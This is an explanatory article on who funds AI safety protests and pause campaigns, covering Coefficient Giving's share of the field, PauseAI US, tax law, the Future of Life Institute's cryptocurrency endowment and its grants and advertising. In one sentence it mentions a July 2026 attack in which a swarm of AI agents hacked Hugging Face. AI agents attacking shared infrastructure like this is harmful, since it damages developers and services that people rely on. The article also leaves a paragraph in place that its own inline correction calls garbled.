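# Who funds AI safety public campaigns and pause groups outside the largest philanthropy

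## What are outside tactics, and why did they need other funders?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Much of the field depends on donations, most of which come through one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of the AI grants Coefficient recommends. Coefficient has funded research, training and policy analysis on a scale no other donor has matched. It has largely avoided funding protests and mass campaigns, so groups that wanted to put public pressure on AI companies had to find money elsewhere.

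Inside tactics use access and expertise to try to influence AI development, through research, work within the laboratories, and private advice to officials. A recent example followed the July 2026 attack in which a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient helped start and still funds. This kind of influence depends on the company continuing to grant access.

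Outside tactics are attempts to influence AI development through public pressure, such as open letters, advertising, mass lobbying by constituents, protests and boycotts. Campaigners don't need an invitation to use them, but they do need many supporters, or at least public attention. These tactics can also annoy the people with whom insiders want to stay on good terms.

### From open letters to blockades

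The mildest outside tactic is the open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that campaigns, lobbies and makes grants on extreme risks from technology, used one to ask laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. An open letter's influence depends on the standing of its signatories, and many of those who signed this one worked in the field, which makes it similar to an inside tactic.

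Another outside tactic is advertising, which buys attention. FLI's Digital Media Accelerator, which pays people who make online content about AI safety, is an example or close to one. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's donors by an online grant platform, the programme now prioritises content on the industry's "race-to-replace", on escalating harms and on loss of control.

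Constituent lobbying means asking voters to press their own representatives, which PauseAI US does alongside its protests. It is a pause group, meaning its main public demand is to halt the training of more capable general-purpose AI systems until agreed safety conditions are met. Holly Elmore, who founded and runs it, stresses that it is legally separate from the other organisations that use the PauseAI name.

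One outside tactic is legal protest at a company's offices. In 2023, Elmore and other demonstrators gathered at Meta's office in San Francisco to object to the company releasing its models for anyone to download. They handed employees copies of a research paper on the subject.

Civil disobedience breaks the law on purpose. Members of a group called Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested some of them. Elmore says she threw Stop AI's founders out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. Donors who pay for lawful protest have to consider that outsiders sometimes miss the difference. In an online argument with Elmore in late 2025, one critic blamed PauseAI for disrupting a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, then withdrew the complaint after learning that the hecklers came from Stop AI.

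How confrontational a tactic is doesn't depend on how drastic its demand is. FLI's letter was a mild tactic, but it asked for a pause, which most laboratories regard as an extreme request. A donor who turns a group down might therefore object to marches, to the idea of a pause, or to both.

### One funder's share

Manifund's table of thirteen funders shows that Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025, roughly 72% of the total of about $566 million. The table was last updated on November 1, and its forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient out of about $1.85 billion, or 54%.

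These numbers are rough. About $85 million of the 2025 figure came from a Coefficient fund for catastrophic risks in general; without it, the share falls to about 67%. The billion for 2026 also covers all catastrophic risks, including biological ones. The table counts some money twice and leaves out FLI, although FLI's published grants for 2025 came to only $7 million. The share seems to be between two thirds and three quarters for 2025, and about half for 2026.

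I would not read much good news into the drop for groups that Coefficient will not fund, because $250 million of the 2026 total is a guess at what the OpenAI Foundation will give.

[Correction: the paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted. The next one replaces it.]

The drop helps outside groups less than it seems to. About $250 million of the 2026 total is an estimate of what the OpenAI Foundation will give. That foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a group that pickets OpenAI can hardly count on the foundation's support. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also observed that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in many new large donors. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

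AI safety has one dominant donor, Good Ventures, so its refusal removes most of the money an applicant could seek. Benjamin Todd estimated the effect in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024), after serving as an evaluator in another funder's grant round. He guessed that organisations in the categories Good Ventures would not support could reach only about 25% of the philanthropic capital. He also estimated that in that round they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher, meaning that each dollar had to promise that much more good. These are one insider's estimates, made chiefly with think tanks and research groups in mind, but protest groups face the same restriction.

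Concentrated funding also affects groups that do get the money. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Jack Lewars (2026) compares Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. He thinks many grantees could not find another majority funder if their main one withdrew. He recalls strategy meetings in which staff asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. A charity in that position may drop an idea for a public campaign before any grantmaker has seen it.

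Lewars himself sets out a respectable case against having more funders. When each funder can act alone, a project needs to convince only the most optimistic one, so adding funders raises the chance that somebody backs a harmful project. Anyone who thinks that protest will discredit AI safety, or harden the companies against it, will see a single cautious funder as a safeguard. Lewars answers that a few professional funders who share their assessments run little of this risk, while a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. He runs an advisory business for donors and admits the conflict of interest.

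### What Coefficient has said, and what Elmore says

Coefficient Giving agrees that the field relies on it too heavily. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and invited others to correct its blind spots. It said some excellent opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups, fall outside Good Ventures' scope. It estimated that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending.

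The article mentions neither protest nor a pause. Its examples of past successes include tests of dangerous capabilities, data on AI trends, research on controlling untrustworthy models, and courses whose graduates work in governments and AI companies, but no public campaigns. These examples are not a full list of grants, and the article is positive about new initiatives in advocacy and communications. Still, they fit what Luke Muehlhauser, who works on the funder's AI governance grants, wrote in late 2024: most of the AI funding had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge, not to advocacy for specific interventions.

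Muehlhauser also gives his personal view in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He thinks people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest barrier to action is a lack of political will. But he credits most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. Someone with this view can decline to fund a march without having a hidden motive.

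In late 2024, Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons". A year later, she said that in 2023 it had given her "nonsensical reasons" for refusing to explore a pause, either as a policy or as a subject for advocacy. She now accuses it of lying to her and says its real motive was to serve the interests of the AI company Anthropic.

She offered no evidence of that motive, and her account leaves out the reasons she was given in 2023, so readers can't judge from it whether they were nonsensical. Muehlhauser came closest to a reply in 2024, before she made the charge and without naming her, when he wrote that most guesses he had seen about why Open Philanthropy declined a grant were wrong. He added that he considered the frontier companies' safety precautions inadequate, and that organisations Open Philanthropy had directed money to regularly advocated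 policies that nearly all those companies opposed. According to Manifund, Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in and donate the equity to a malaria charity. That policy was announced three years after the refusal, so it can't establish the reason for it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in the same community, has offered a different explanation. In a podcast introduced in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), he claimed that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. From then on, he said, a project had to be obviously safe for the funder's reputation, not merely safe. Protest would fail that test almost by definition. Habryka's dates only partly fit Elmore's, and he isn't neutral either, since his own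 organisation has had to look for money outside Good Ventures. According to the record, Coefficient put its money into inside work and Elmore says it turned her down, but its reasons are still disputed.

### What US tax law allows

American tax law pushes in the same direction. A 501(c)(3) is a charity in the ordinary sense. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the charity may not support candidates for office and may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities. Because the law leaves "substantial" vague, many charities elect a numerical test under section 501(h). The test allows a charity to spend on lobbying:

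- 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending on its charitable purposes
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million a year

A charity may spend only a quarter of its lobbying allowance on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the general public to contact legislators about particular legislation. A charity that spends $1 million a year may spend up to $175,000 on lobbying, including no more than $43,750 on grassroots lobbying. This tighter limit applies to the kind of lobbying a mass campaign wants to do. A rally or an advertisement that takes no position on specific legislation generally does not count as lobbying.

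A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit to further its social purpose, and may do some election work so long as that is not its main activity. Its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Private foundations such as Good Ventures face stricter rules than ordinary charities. They cannot contribute to political campaigns, and they pay a penalty tax if they earmark grants for lobbying, though they may give general support to a charity that does some lobbying.

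Elmore began as a lone organiser, funded by gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from people who did not need the tax deduction, plus a grant to her as an individual. She then set up PauseAI US as a 501(c)(3) and a sister body, the PauseAI US Action Fund, as a 501(c)(4), which she said could take more than a year and a half. In the meantime, Manifund acted as fiscal sponsor, lending the group its charitable status so that she could apply to foundations. Even so, she wrote, many common sources of charitable money exclude a political organisation like hers. Some funds can give only to registered charities, and others would rather not police a grantee's lobbying or be drawn into politics.

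The law favours donors who can do without a tax deduction, or who already hold money free of another foundation's restrictions, but it only partly explains why outside tactics needed other funders. It would have allowed a foundation to support lawful protest by a charity, and it allows a billionaire to give personal money to a 501(c)(4).

Three sources filled part of the gap. A very large cryptocurrency gift in 2021 let FLI pay for campaigns out of its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has several evaluators recommend grants, mainly of money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, although Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. Individuals also give directly to pause groups. Some do so for the reason given in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), which is that research may well fail to make superintelligent AI safe in time, so pressing governments to pause or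 slow its development looks more promising.

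## How did a cryptocurrency gift give the Future of Life Institute its endowment?

FLI was a small charity for its first seven years. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in its database of Form 990s, the annual tax returns most US charities must file, shows that FLI declared $13.5 million in total income from 2014 to 2020 and never more than $3.3 million in a year. In 2020 it took in $482,000, spent almost all of it, and reported no pay for officers or staff.

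According to the *Finances* page of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Elon Musk provided seed funding for the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety shortly after FLI was founded in 2014. FLI received between $2.1 million and $3.3 million a year in contributions from 2015 to 2019, so any part of Musk's gift that passed through its own books was either modest or came in instalments. The EA Forum's entry on FLI also lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

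In 2021 the Future of Life Institute declared contributions of $670.5 million, about fifty times everything it had raised before. Nearly all of it came from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who gave it in the memecoin Shiba Inu.

### Half the supply of Shiba Inu

In August 2020, someone using the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency named after a dog breed and meant to compete with Dogecoin, an earlier joke currency. Ryoshi then sent half of all the coins to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, as Fortune (2021) reported. Buterin had not asked for them, but anyone who knows a wallet's public address can send tokens to it.

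Buterin later said that the makers of several dog-themed tokens gave him coins as marketing, according to a report on the website of the exchange MEXC. A famous holder made a coin look more respectable. The gift also kept half of Shiba Inu's supply off the market for as long as he held it, and Ryoshi wrote that the coin would grow and survive if Buterin did not sell.

By spring 2021, a craze for dog coins such as Shiba Inu had made Buterin's holding worth billions of dollars on paper, and he started giving it away. He gave a tenth of the available Shiba Inu coins to CryptoRelief, a fund that Sandeep Nailwal had founded in April to help India through its second wave of Covid-19. He also gave the fund other dog coins and about $1.8 million in ether, Ethereum's own currency. That same year, he gave FLI another large parcel of Shiba Inu.

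Fortune reported that the price of Shiba Inu fell 33% after the gift to India, which cut the combined value of the coins by nearly $4 billion. Akita Inu fell 44% and Dogelon Mars 57%. Traders had probably assumed that Buterin's tokens would never be sold, and now a charity that needed money owned some of them.

### Why the figures for the gift differ

FLI booked Buterin's gift at $665.8 million. According to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, Buterin said in March 2026 that he had expected FLI to cash out no more than $10–25 million, but that it cashed out about $500 million.

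All of these numbers could have been reported honestly. The $665.8 million is a paper value, because charities record a gift at its fair value when it arrives, which for a traded token is roughly the quoted price times the number of tokens. But a quoted price only reflects the latest trades, which are usually small. Anyone selling a large holding soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept lower and lower prices.

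To see how steep the fall can be, suppose a token trades through one automated pool, a common arrangement in cryptocurrency, that holds 1 million tokens and $1 million. The token's price is the dollars divided by the tokens, or $1. The pool keeps the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars constant, here at 1 trillion.

A charity owns another 1 million tokens, worth $1 million on paper, and sells them all to the pool. The pool now has 2 million tokens, so under the rule it must have $500,000 left. The charity receives the other $500,000, an average of 50 cents a token, and the price falls to 25 cents. If the charity instead sold 9 million tokens, worth $9 million on paper, the pool would have 10 million tokens and $100,000. The charity would receive $900,000, a tenth of the paper value, and the price would fall to one cent.

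In general, if a seller has *n* times as many tokens as the pool, selling them all brings in 1/(*n* + 1) of their paper value. The seller can never get more than the dollars buyers have already put into the pool.

Buterin evidently thought FLI was in the second charity's position or worse, since $10–25 million is between 1.5% and 4% of the booked value. FLI did far better. Its 2021 return reported a loss of $123.6 million on assets it sold. FLI had owned only $2.4 million before the gift, so almost all of the loss must come from selling Buterin's tokens for less than their booked value. Subtracting the loss from the booked value of $665.8 million leaves about $542 million, or 81%. This rough reconstruction fits both Buterin's "about $500 million" and the $537.1 million in net assets FLI reported at year-end.

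The example leaves out new buyers, who have time to arrive when a seller spreads its sales over weeks. Retail investors were still buying Shiba Inu frantically around November 2021, and the market was much deeper than Buterin had believed.

FLI alone must have realised about $500 million from the gift, although MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026) attributes the nearly $500 million to FLI and CryptoRelief together. FLI alone had more than that at the end of 2021, and CryptoRelief had collected about $430 million from all its donors by October of that year.

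Buterin had expected to give FLI $10–25 million, which would have been comparable to everything it had raised in its history. He ended up giving twenty to fifty times as much as he had expected, which is part of his later complaint about how FLI used the money.

### Where the money went

FLI held the money under its own name only briefly. The table shows its finances in millions of dollars. The figures through 2024 come from ProPublica, and those for 2025 come from FLI's *Financial Statements*.

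| Year | Contributions received | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 4.3 |

The assets of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) seem to have fallen by half a billion dollars in 2022. Most of the drop came from $372.7 million in grants to other charities and a $150.8 million loss on investments, according to its *Statements of Financial Position* for that year. FLI spent only $6.3 million on its own programmes and administration.

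The largest traceable grant, $162.6 million, set up the Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. According to the foundation's first tax return, republished on the site Siviq, its board consisted of four of FLI's five directors, and it had no employees. At the end of 2022 it held $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities, with smaller amounts in hedge funds and private companies. These assets are the main part of what FLI calls its endowment.

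A further $25.0 million went to another new sister organization, the Future of Life Foundation. That was almost all of the foundation's income for 2022, according to Cause IQ, a database of non-profits.

These two grants leave about $185 million of the 2022 total unexplained. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a site for grant seekers, lists many of FLI's grants but misdates some, putting the $162.6 million in 2025, three years late. The smaller grants on its list that could date from 2022 total about $20 million. Even if they all do, about $165 million went to recipients these databases don't name.

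The missing money may have gone abroad, though this is a guess. FLI's 2024 return breaks down its foreign grants by region without naming the recipients, and its sister organizations include Future of Life Europe and Future of Life Asia. Any estimate of how long the money will last depends a good deal on whether it went to them.

Some of the money also went into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity. The donor gives up the money permanently but keeps advising the charity on where to send it. In 2022 Lightcone put $10 million into one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and told the tax authorities that it "closely advises and monitors" what happens to the money. Kindora lists two more payments to the same charity, $10 million from FLI and $8.5 million from Lightcone, described in similar terms. The donor's tax return shows the payment to the charity but not who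 finally receives the money.

Since then Lightcone has been sending money back to FLI. Kindora lists a $21.05 million grant dated 2026, but FLI's audited accounts for 2024 record a gift of investments of exactly that amount, so the date must be wrong. In 2025 Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million.

Outside donors now give FLI very little. FLI reports more than 1,800 donations since its founding, but in 2024 donors other than its related organisations gave a total of $86,620. In 2025, contributions from sources other than Lightcone totalled less than $37,000. FLI is backed by a much larger fund with nearly the same directors, although its own balance sheet looks like that of a charity living from year to year.

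### Checking the $58.8 million

FLI's filings rule out the claim, made on some secondary websites, that it transferred $58.8 million to the Future of Life Foundation between 2022 and 2024. FLI gave the foundation $25.0 million in 2022. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, its grants to all charities totaled $9.2 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024. Even if all the grants from those two years had gone to the foundation, the three-year total would have been $41.5 million. The foundation also does not appear in the list of US grants on FLI's 2024 return, which Siviq also republishes.

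The figure isn't the total for all the sister bodies either. Lightcone received $162.6 million in 2022 and another $6.5 million later, probably in 2023. With the $25.0 million for the Future of Life Foundation, FLI's known transfers to the two bodies come to about $194 million.

The error may come from FLI's legal form. FLI is a "supporting organisation" of the Future of Life Foundation, meaning a charity that exists to further another charity's mission, so on its 2024 return it entered its entire spending, $17.4 million, as support for the foundation. Someone who mistook such entries for payments, and added FLI's total spending in 2023 and 2024 to the real $25.0 million, would get $58.7 million. This closely matches the mistaken figure, though the match could be a coincidence.

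Other second-hand numbers need the same caution. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* entry puts FLI's 2023 grants at $15.7 million, but the site's own fact-check marks that figure "unverifiable", and the audited accounts report $9.2 million.

### What the money allows that fundraising does not

The most obvious benefit of the endowment is that FLI can increase its spending quickly. Its spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025, mostly because of grants and media work. FLI needed only a transfer from Lightcone to cover the increase, whereas a charity that relies on donations each year would first have had to persuade donors to give another $29 million. FLI spent nothing on fundraising in 2025.

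FLI can also afford to turn money down. It refuses donations from governments, large technology companies and anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Musk's company, SpaceXAI. This policy costs FLI little, but it would be costly for a campaign group that relied on donations to meet its payroll.

FLI also doesn't have to worry that a controversial campaign will put off its main funder, Lightcone, because most of FLI's directors sit on Lightcone's board. Coefficient's grantees may have that worry about their funder. Holly Elmore's early donors, by contrast with Lightcone, could stop giving at any time.

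A US charity generally has to draw a good part of its income from the public, or the law treats it as a private foundation, which faces stricter lobbying rules. FLI would struggle to pass that test, because 99% of its 2025 income came from one donor. But it is a supporting organisation, which qualifies as a public charity through its tie to another charity, so it keeps an ordinary charity's lobbying allowance. In 2024 it used about $400,000 of the $1 million maximum.

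This independence also has drawbacks. Raising money every year is tiresome, but it gives donors a regular chance to stop funding something that isn't working. FLI's directors face no such check. FLI also bears the investment risk, and its losses in 2022 would have paid for more than three years of work at its 2025 rate of spending.

### How long it will last

In the strict sense, an endowment is a fund whose donor requires the charity to preserve the capital and spend only the returns. Buterin attached no conditions to his gift, and FLI calls the money "funds functioning as an endowment". The directors are free to spend the capital, and at their current rate of spending they are doing so. To spend $46.2 million a year indefinitely at a 5% return, FLI would need about $924 million, well above even the paper value of the gift.

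Kindora's latest figure for Lightcone's assets is $174.4 million, apparently for the end of 2024. Subtracting the $45.2 million that Lightcone paid FLI in 2025 leaves about $129 million. If FLI keeps spending $46.2 million a year and raises nothing elsewhere, the money will last 2.8 years from the start of 2026, until late 2028. Investment returns of 5% a year would extend that to just over three years.

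FLI could make its $129 million last much longer by cutting grants. In 2025 it gave $26.7 million to other charities, far more than the roughly $7 million in grants it has published for that year. It spent another $19.5 million on its own staff, advertising, events and other costs, and $129 million would cover those for more than six and a half years.

If about $180 million of the 2022 grants went into a fund that FLI can still draw on, and that fund is still intact, FLI would have access to about $309 million in total. At its 2025 rate of spending, that would last nearly seven years without returns, and more than eight with returns of 5%.

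## What has the Future of Life Institute paid for?

FLI first spent its new wealth on research. It announced a $25 million grant programme for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, on 3 June 2021, according to its list of announcements. Max Tegmark, the physicist who is FLI's president, presented the programme on FLI's podcast with two of its grants staff. They planned to spread the money over several years.

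Part of the new grantmaking went to the Vitalik Buterin fellowships, which pay tuition, a stipend and research costs for young AI safety researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025), only three PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher joined that year. FLI also committed millions of dollars to research on nuclear war, including its effects on crops and the ozone layer. It had already run two rounds of AI safety grants, in 2015 and 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Archives*.

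Meanwhile FLI was becoming an organisation that could run campaigns. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes how the institute, once run largely by volunteers with a handful of staff, began turning into an international organisation in 2021. The table breaks down its spending since 2022, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Grants | FLI's own programmes | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
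| 2022 | 372.7 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 26.7 | 17.6 | 1.9 |

The 2022 grants mainly moved the endowment out of FLI, so they are weak evidence of FLI's priorities. FLI's spending on its own programmes more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, but this included policy staff and conferences, so only part of it paid for outside tactics such as advertising.

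FLI tries to influence AI policy by running campaigns under its own name, lobbying officials, and giving grants to other campaigners.

### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's best-known campaign, the open letter of March 2023, was probably one of its cheapest. The signatories asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree. More than 33,000 people signed, by the institute's count.

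FLI has not published what the letter cost. In 2023 it spent $3.2 million on what it calls scientific and technical education and outreach, which also covered other public work. An open letter needs little more than a web page and some staff time, because well-known signatories attract attention without paid advertising.

FLI's staff worked to keep the subject in the news by writing newspaper articles, giving interviews and releasing a video six months after the letter. They counted more than 1,300 articles that mentioned FLI within half a year. FLI also worked with a film company on *Artificial Escalation*, a short drama about AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

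FLI's 2023 report lists 16 grants worth about $8.6 million in total, and very little of that money went to campaigning. The largest grant, $1.86 million, went to FAR AI, which runs AI safety research. Another $1.4 million went to the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, partly to develop measures that laboratories could base commitments on. Redwood Research, which Coefficient also funds, received $500,000.

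The grant closest to campaigning was $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, for policy work and for making the field's messages more consistent. So in the year FLI asked the laboratories to pause, most of its published grants went to technical and policy work of the kind Coefficient also favored. These grants were consistent with the call for a pause, which would give safety researchers more time. But judged by its grants alone, FLI would have looked like a conventional research funder.

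FLI's outreach spending then fell to $2.1 million in 2024, according to the institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026). One of the few projects with a published price is FLI's 2024 contest for works that explain superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a general audience. The contest drew more than 180 entries, and FLI paid $70,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for the short film *Writing Doom*.

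### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

FLI's policy work grew while its outreach shrank. FLI spent $2.2 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy in 2023 and $5.3 million in 2024. In 2024, nine of its 22 staff worked mainly on policy, and four worked on communications or the podcast. Much of the policy work consists of advising officials, which is an inside tactic.

FLI worked for years in Brussels on the European Union's AI Act, a broad law that also covers general-purpose models and came into force in August 2024. FLI then built a website that helps people navigate the text, and it publishes a newsletter on how officials are applying the law. It is listed in the EU's lobbying register and has filed its accounts with the German parliament's.

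US senators invited Tegmark to speak at a forum on AI in October 2023. He recommended a central federal agency, mandatory cybersecurity standards, more public money for research, and legal liability for developers for harm their systems cause. The Future of Life Institute's summary of his advice does not mention a pause, although seven months earlier he had signed the letter calling for a six-month one. Lobbyists often ask a legislature for less than they want, because a senator can put a liability rule in a bill but has no obvious way to impose a worldwide pause.

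FLI's main American effort in 2024 was supporting SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. The governor vetoed it. FLI did not blame the veto on its own tactics or a lack of public support, and it predicted that similar bills would soon succeed.

FLI's Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, which began in 2024, combined lobbying with public pressure. It sought to make everyone in a deepfake's supply chain liable for it, from the model's developer onwards. Its allies included the campaign group Control AI, the youth organisation Encode and the National Organization for Women. FLI says the campaign played an "instrumental role" in supporting SB 1047, a bill that failed.

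FLI's AI Safety Index is another mixed case, because its expert assessments are useful to officials and their publication puts pressure on companies. In the first edition, a panel of experts assessed the safety practices of six companies and judged that those trying to build artificial general intelligence had no adequate strategy for keeping it under control.

The policy budget also pays for FLI's campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. FLI helped Costa Rica's government plan a regional conference in 2023, joined meetings in Freetown and Vienna in 2024, and wrote a guide for diplomats. The $5.3 million therefore covers more than work on AI safety legislation.

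FLI reported only about $400,000 as lobbying in 2024, because the legal definition leaves out most research, general advocacy and preparation for summits. FLI did a good deal of summit work. Before Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, FLI circulated a draft declaration and urged governments to meet again every six months. Governments scheduled two more summits, though FLI can't show that its advice was the reason.

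### Grants to other campaigners

FLI broke most clearly with Coefficient's approach in early 2025, when it invited applications from people who wanted to organise the public. The call for applications, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, offered up to $5 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $500,000. Projects could last three years, but FLI would commit only the first year's money at the start and pay the rest if the work went well.

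In the call, FLI argued that many lawmakers already understand the risks of advanced AI in the abstract. They don't act because they aren't convinced that their constituents are worried, and they hear constantly from technology companies. Organised voters might persuade these lawmakers to act, while more research would do little.

FLI's examples of suitable projects included "large-scale protests around imminent AI threats and lawmaker inaction". Applicants had to supply evidence, a timetable and reasons to expect success, and FLI strongly preferred professional organisers. Outside experts reviewed applications confidentially. FLI said it was unlikely to give existing groups general support or to fund highly partisan projects.

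This procedure suits a union or a church better than a new protest group. A union has members, staff and past campaigns to put in its application. A new protest group that wants to respond to next month's news can't wait from a February deadline for a June decision, and it rarely has evidence that its march will work.

FLI chose 14 projects. One mobilises trade unions in Germany and Greece, another organises parents, and a third trains students and workers in fields that AI is disrupting. Another studies how Buddhists in different traditions might engage with AI safety. Two are closely related to calls for a pause. One of these aims to make an international moratorium on scaling up AI a normal idea in politics. For the other, PauseAI US received a grant that the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists as $200,000, much more than the gifts the group started on.

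FLI also supports advocacy through grants outside this programme. The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) records $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", run by a research group that studies marriage and children. The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Security and Technology* lists $242,981, apparently for teaching materials that the institute is developing with a group called AI and Faith. These are the main advocacy grants with published amounts:

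| Recipient | Amount | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | $550,000 | 2025 | AI policy that protects families |
| Center for Humane Technology | $500,000 | 2023 | Policy work and consistent messages |
| The Elders | $294,160 | 2024 | Campaign for "long-view leadership" |
| Encode | $250,000 | 2024 | General support for youth advocacy |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $242,981 | 2025 | Materials for religious communities |
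| PauseAI US | $200,000 | 2025 | Public awareness and local organising |

The years for the last group and the Institute for Security and Technology are based on the assumption that FLI chose projects in June 2025, as planned.

The six grants total about $2.0 million. FLI gave nearly twice as much to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which promotes research and tries to shape policy but is not a campaign group. The association received $1.85 million in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) lists a further $1.95 million. Even after FLI started to pay for organising, its biggest published grants went to professional bodies and think tanks. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, received $1.5 million in 2024 to study how AI affects nuclear weapons, biology and other security problems.

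FLI also funds work meant to change what people hear about AI without asking them to do anything. In 2024 it gave the journalism organisation Tarbell $150,000 to pay reporters who investigate harms from AI. FLI's *2025 Grants* lists support for HITRECORD, which develops films and television about AI, and for a faith-based project in Utah. FLI's *New $4 million grants program!* announces a separate $4 million programme on the concentration of power through AI. Whether any of this is an outside tactic depends on the project. A reporter who investigates an AI company may well increase the pressure on it, but a donor to independent reporting can't choose what the reporter concludes.

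### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 FLI published another, more drastic open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported in its newsletter soon afterwards that more than 50,000 people had signed. FLI has not published the cost of this campaign either.

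The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The 2025 statement calls for a ban with no end date, and its second condition gives the public a say over whether the ban ever ends. But the ban would cover only superintelligence, so a laboratory could accept it and keep training somewhat better models every few months, as long as it didn't think the next one would be superintelligent. There is no agreed threshold for superintelligence, which makes the statement easier to sign than to turn into law.

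FLI also recruited celebrities and political figures, most of whom have no special knowledge of AI. Combs's *'Protect what's human'* lists Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck among the signatories. They help the campaign reach millions of people who have never heard of an AI researcher, and they show that it has support from political opponents such as Rice and Bannon, who agree on little else.

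### Advertising, a declaration and an assembly

FLI began paying for publicity on a much larger scale on 9 February 2026, when it launched a campaign called Protect What's Human. Hardin (2026) wrote in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that it "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. That figure is a ceiling FLI announced in advance, though several news reports described it as an $8 million campaign. FLI's audited accounts stop at the end of 2025, so they don't show how much it spent on the campaign.

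Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that about $1.2 million of the money was for television, streaming and online ads in North Carolina. FLI wanted to persuade state lawmakers that they were running out of time to regulate AI. If FLI spends the full $8 million and doesn't expand the campaign to more states, it will spend an average of about $1.7 million in each of the other four.

The two advertisements Combs describes each last a minute. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and tells viewers that machines cannot raise children. In the other, which is about work, the narrator says "our hands built America", and the advertisement ends by calling for AI regulation. Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son's suicide, has endorsed the campaign and taken a prominent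 part in it.

FLI had already started building a coalition to support the advertisements. According to AIChief (2026), a website that summarised a report in The Verge, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a New Orleans hotel in early January. They included union representatives, conservative academics, strategists who had backed Bernie Sanders, and pro-Trump commentators. The organisers kept the guest list secret, even from the guests, until they entered the room.

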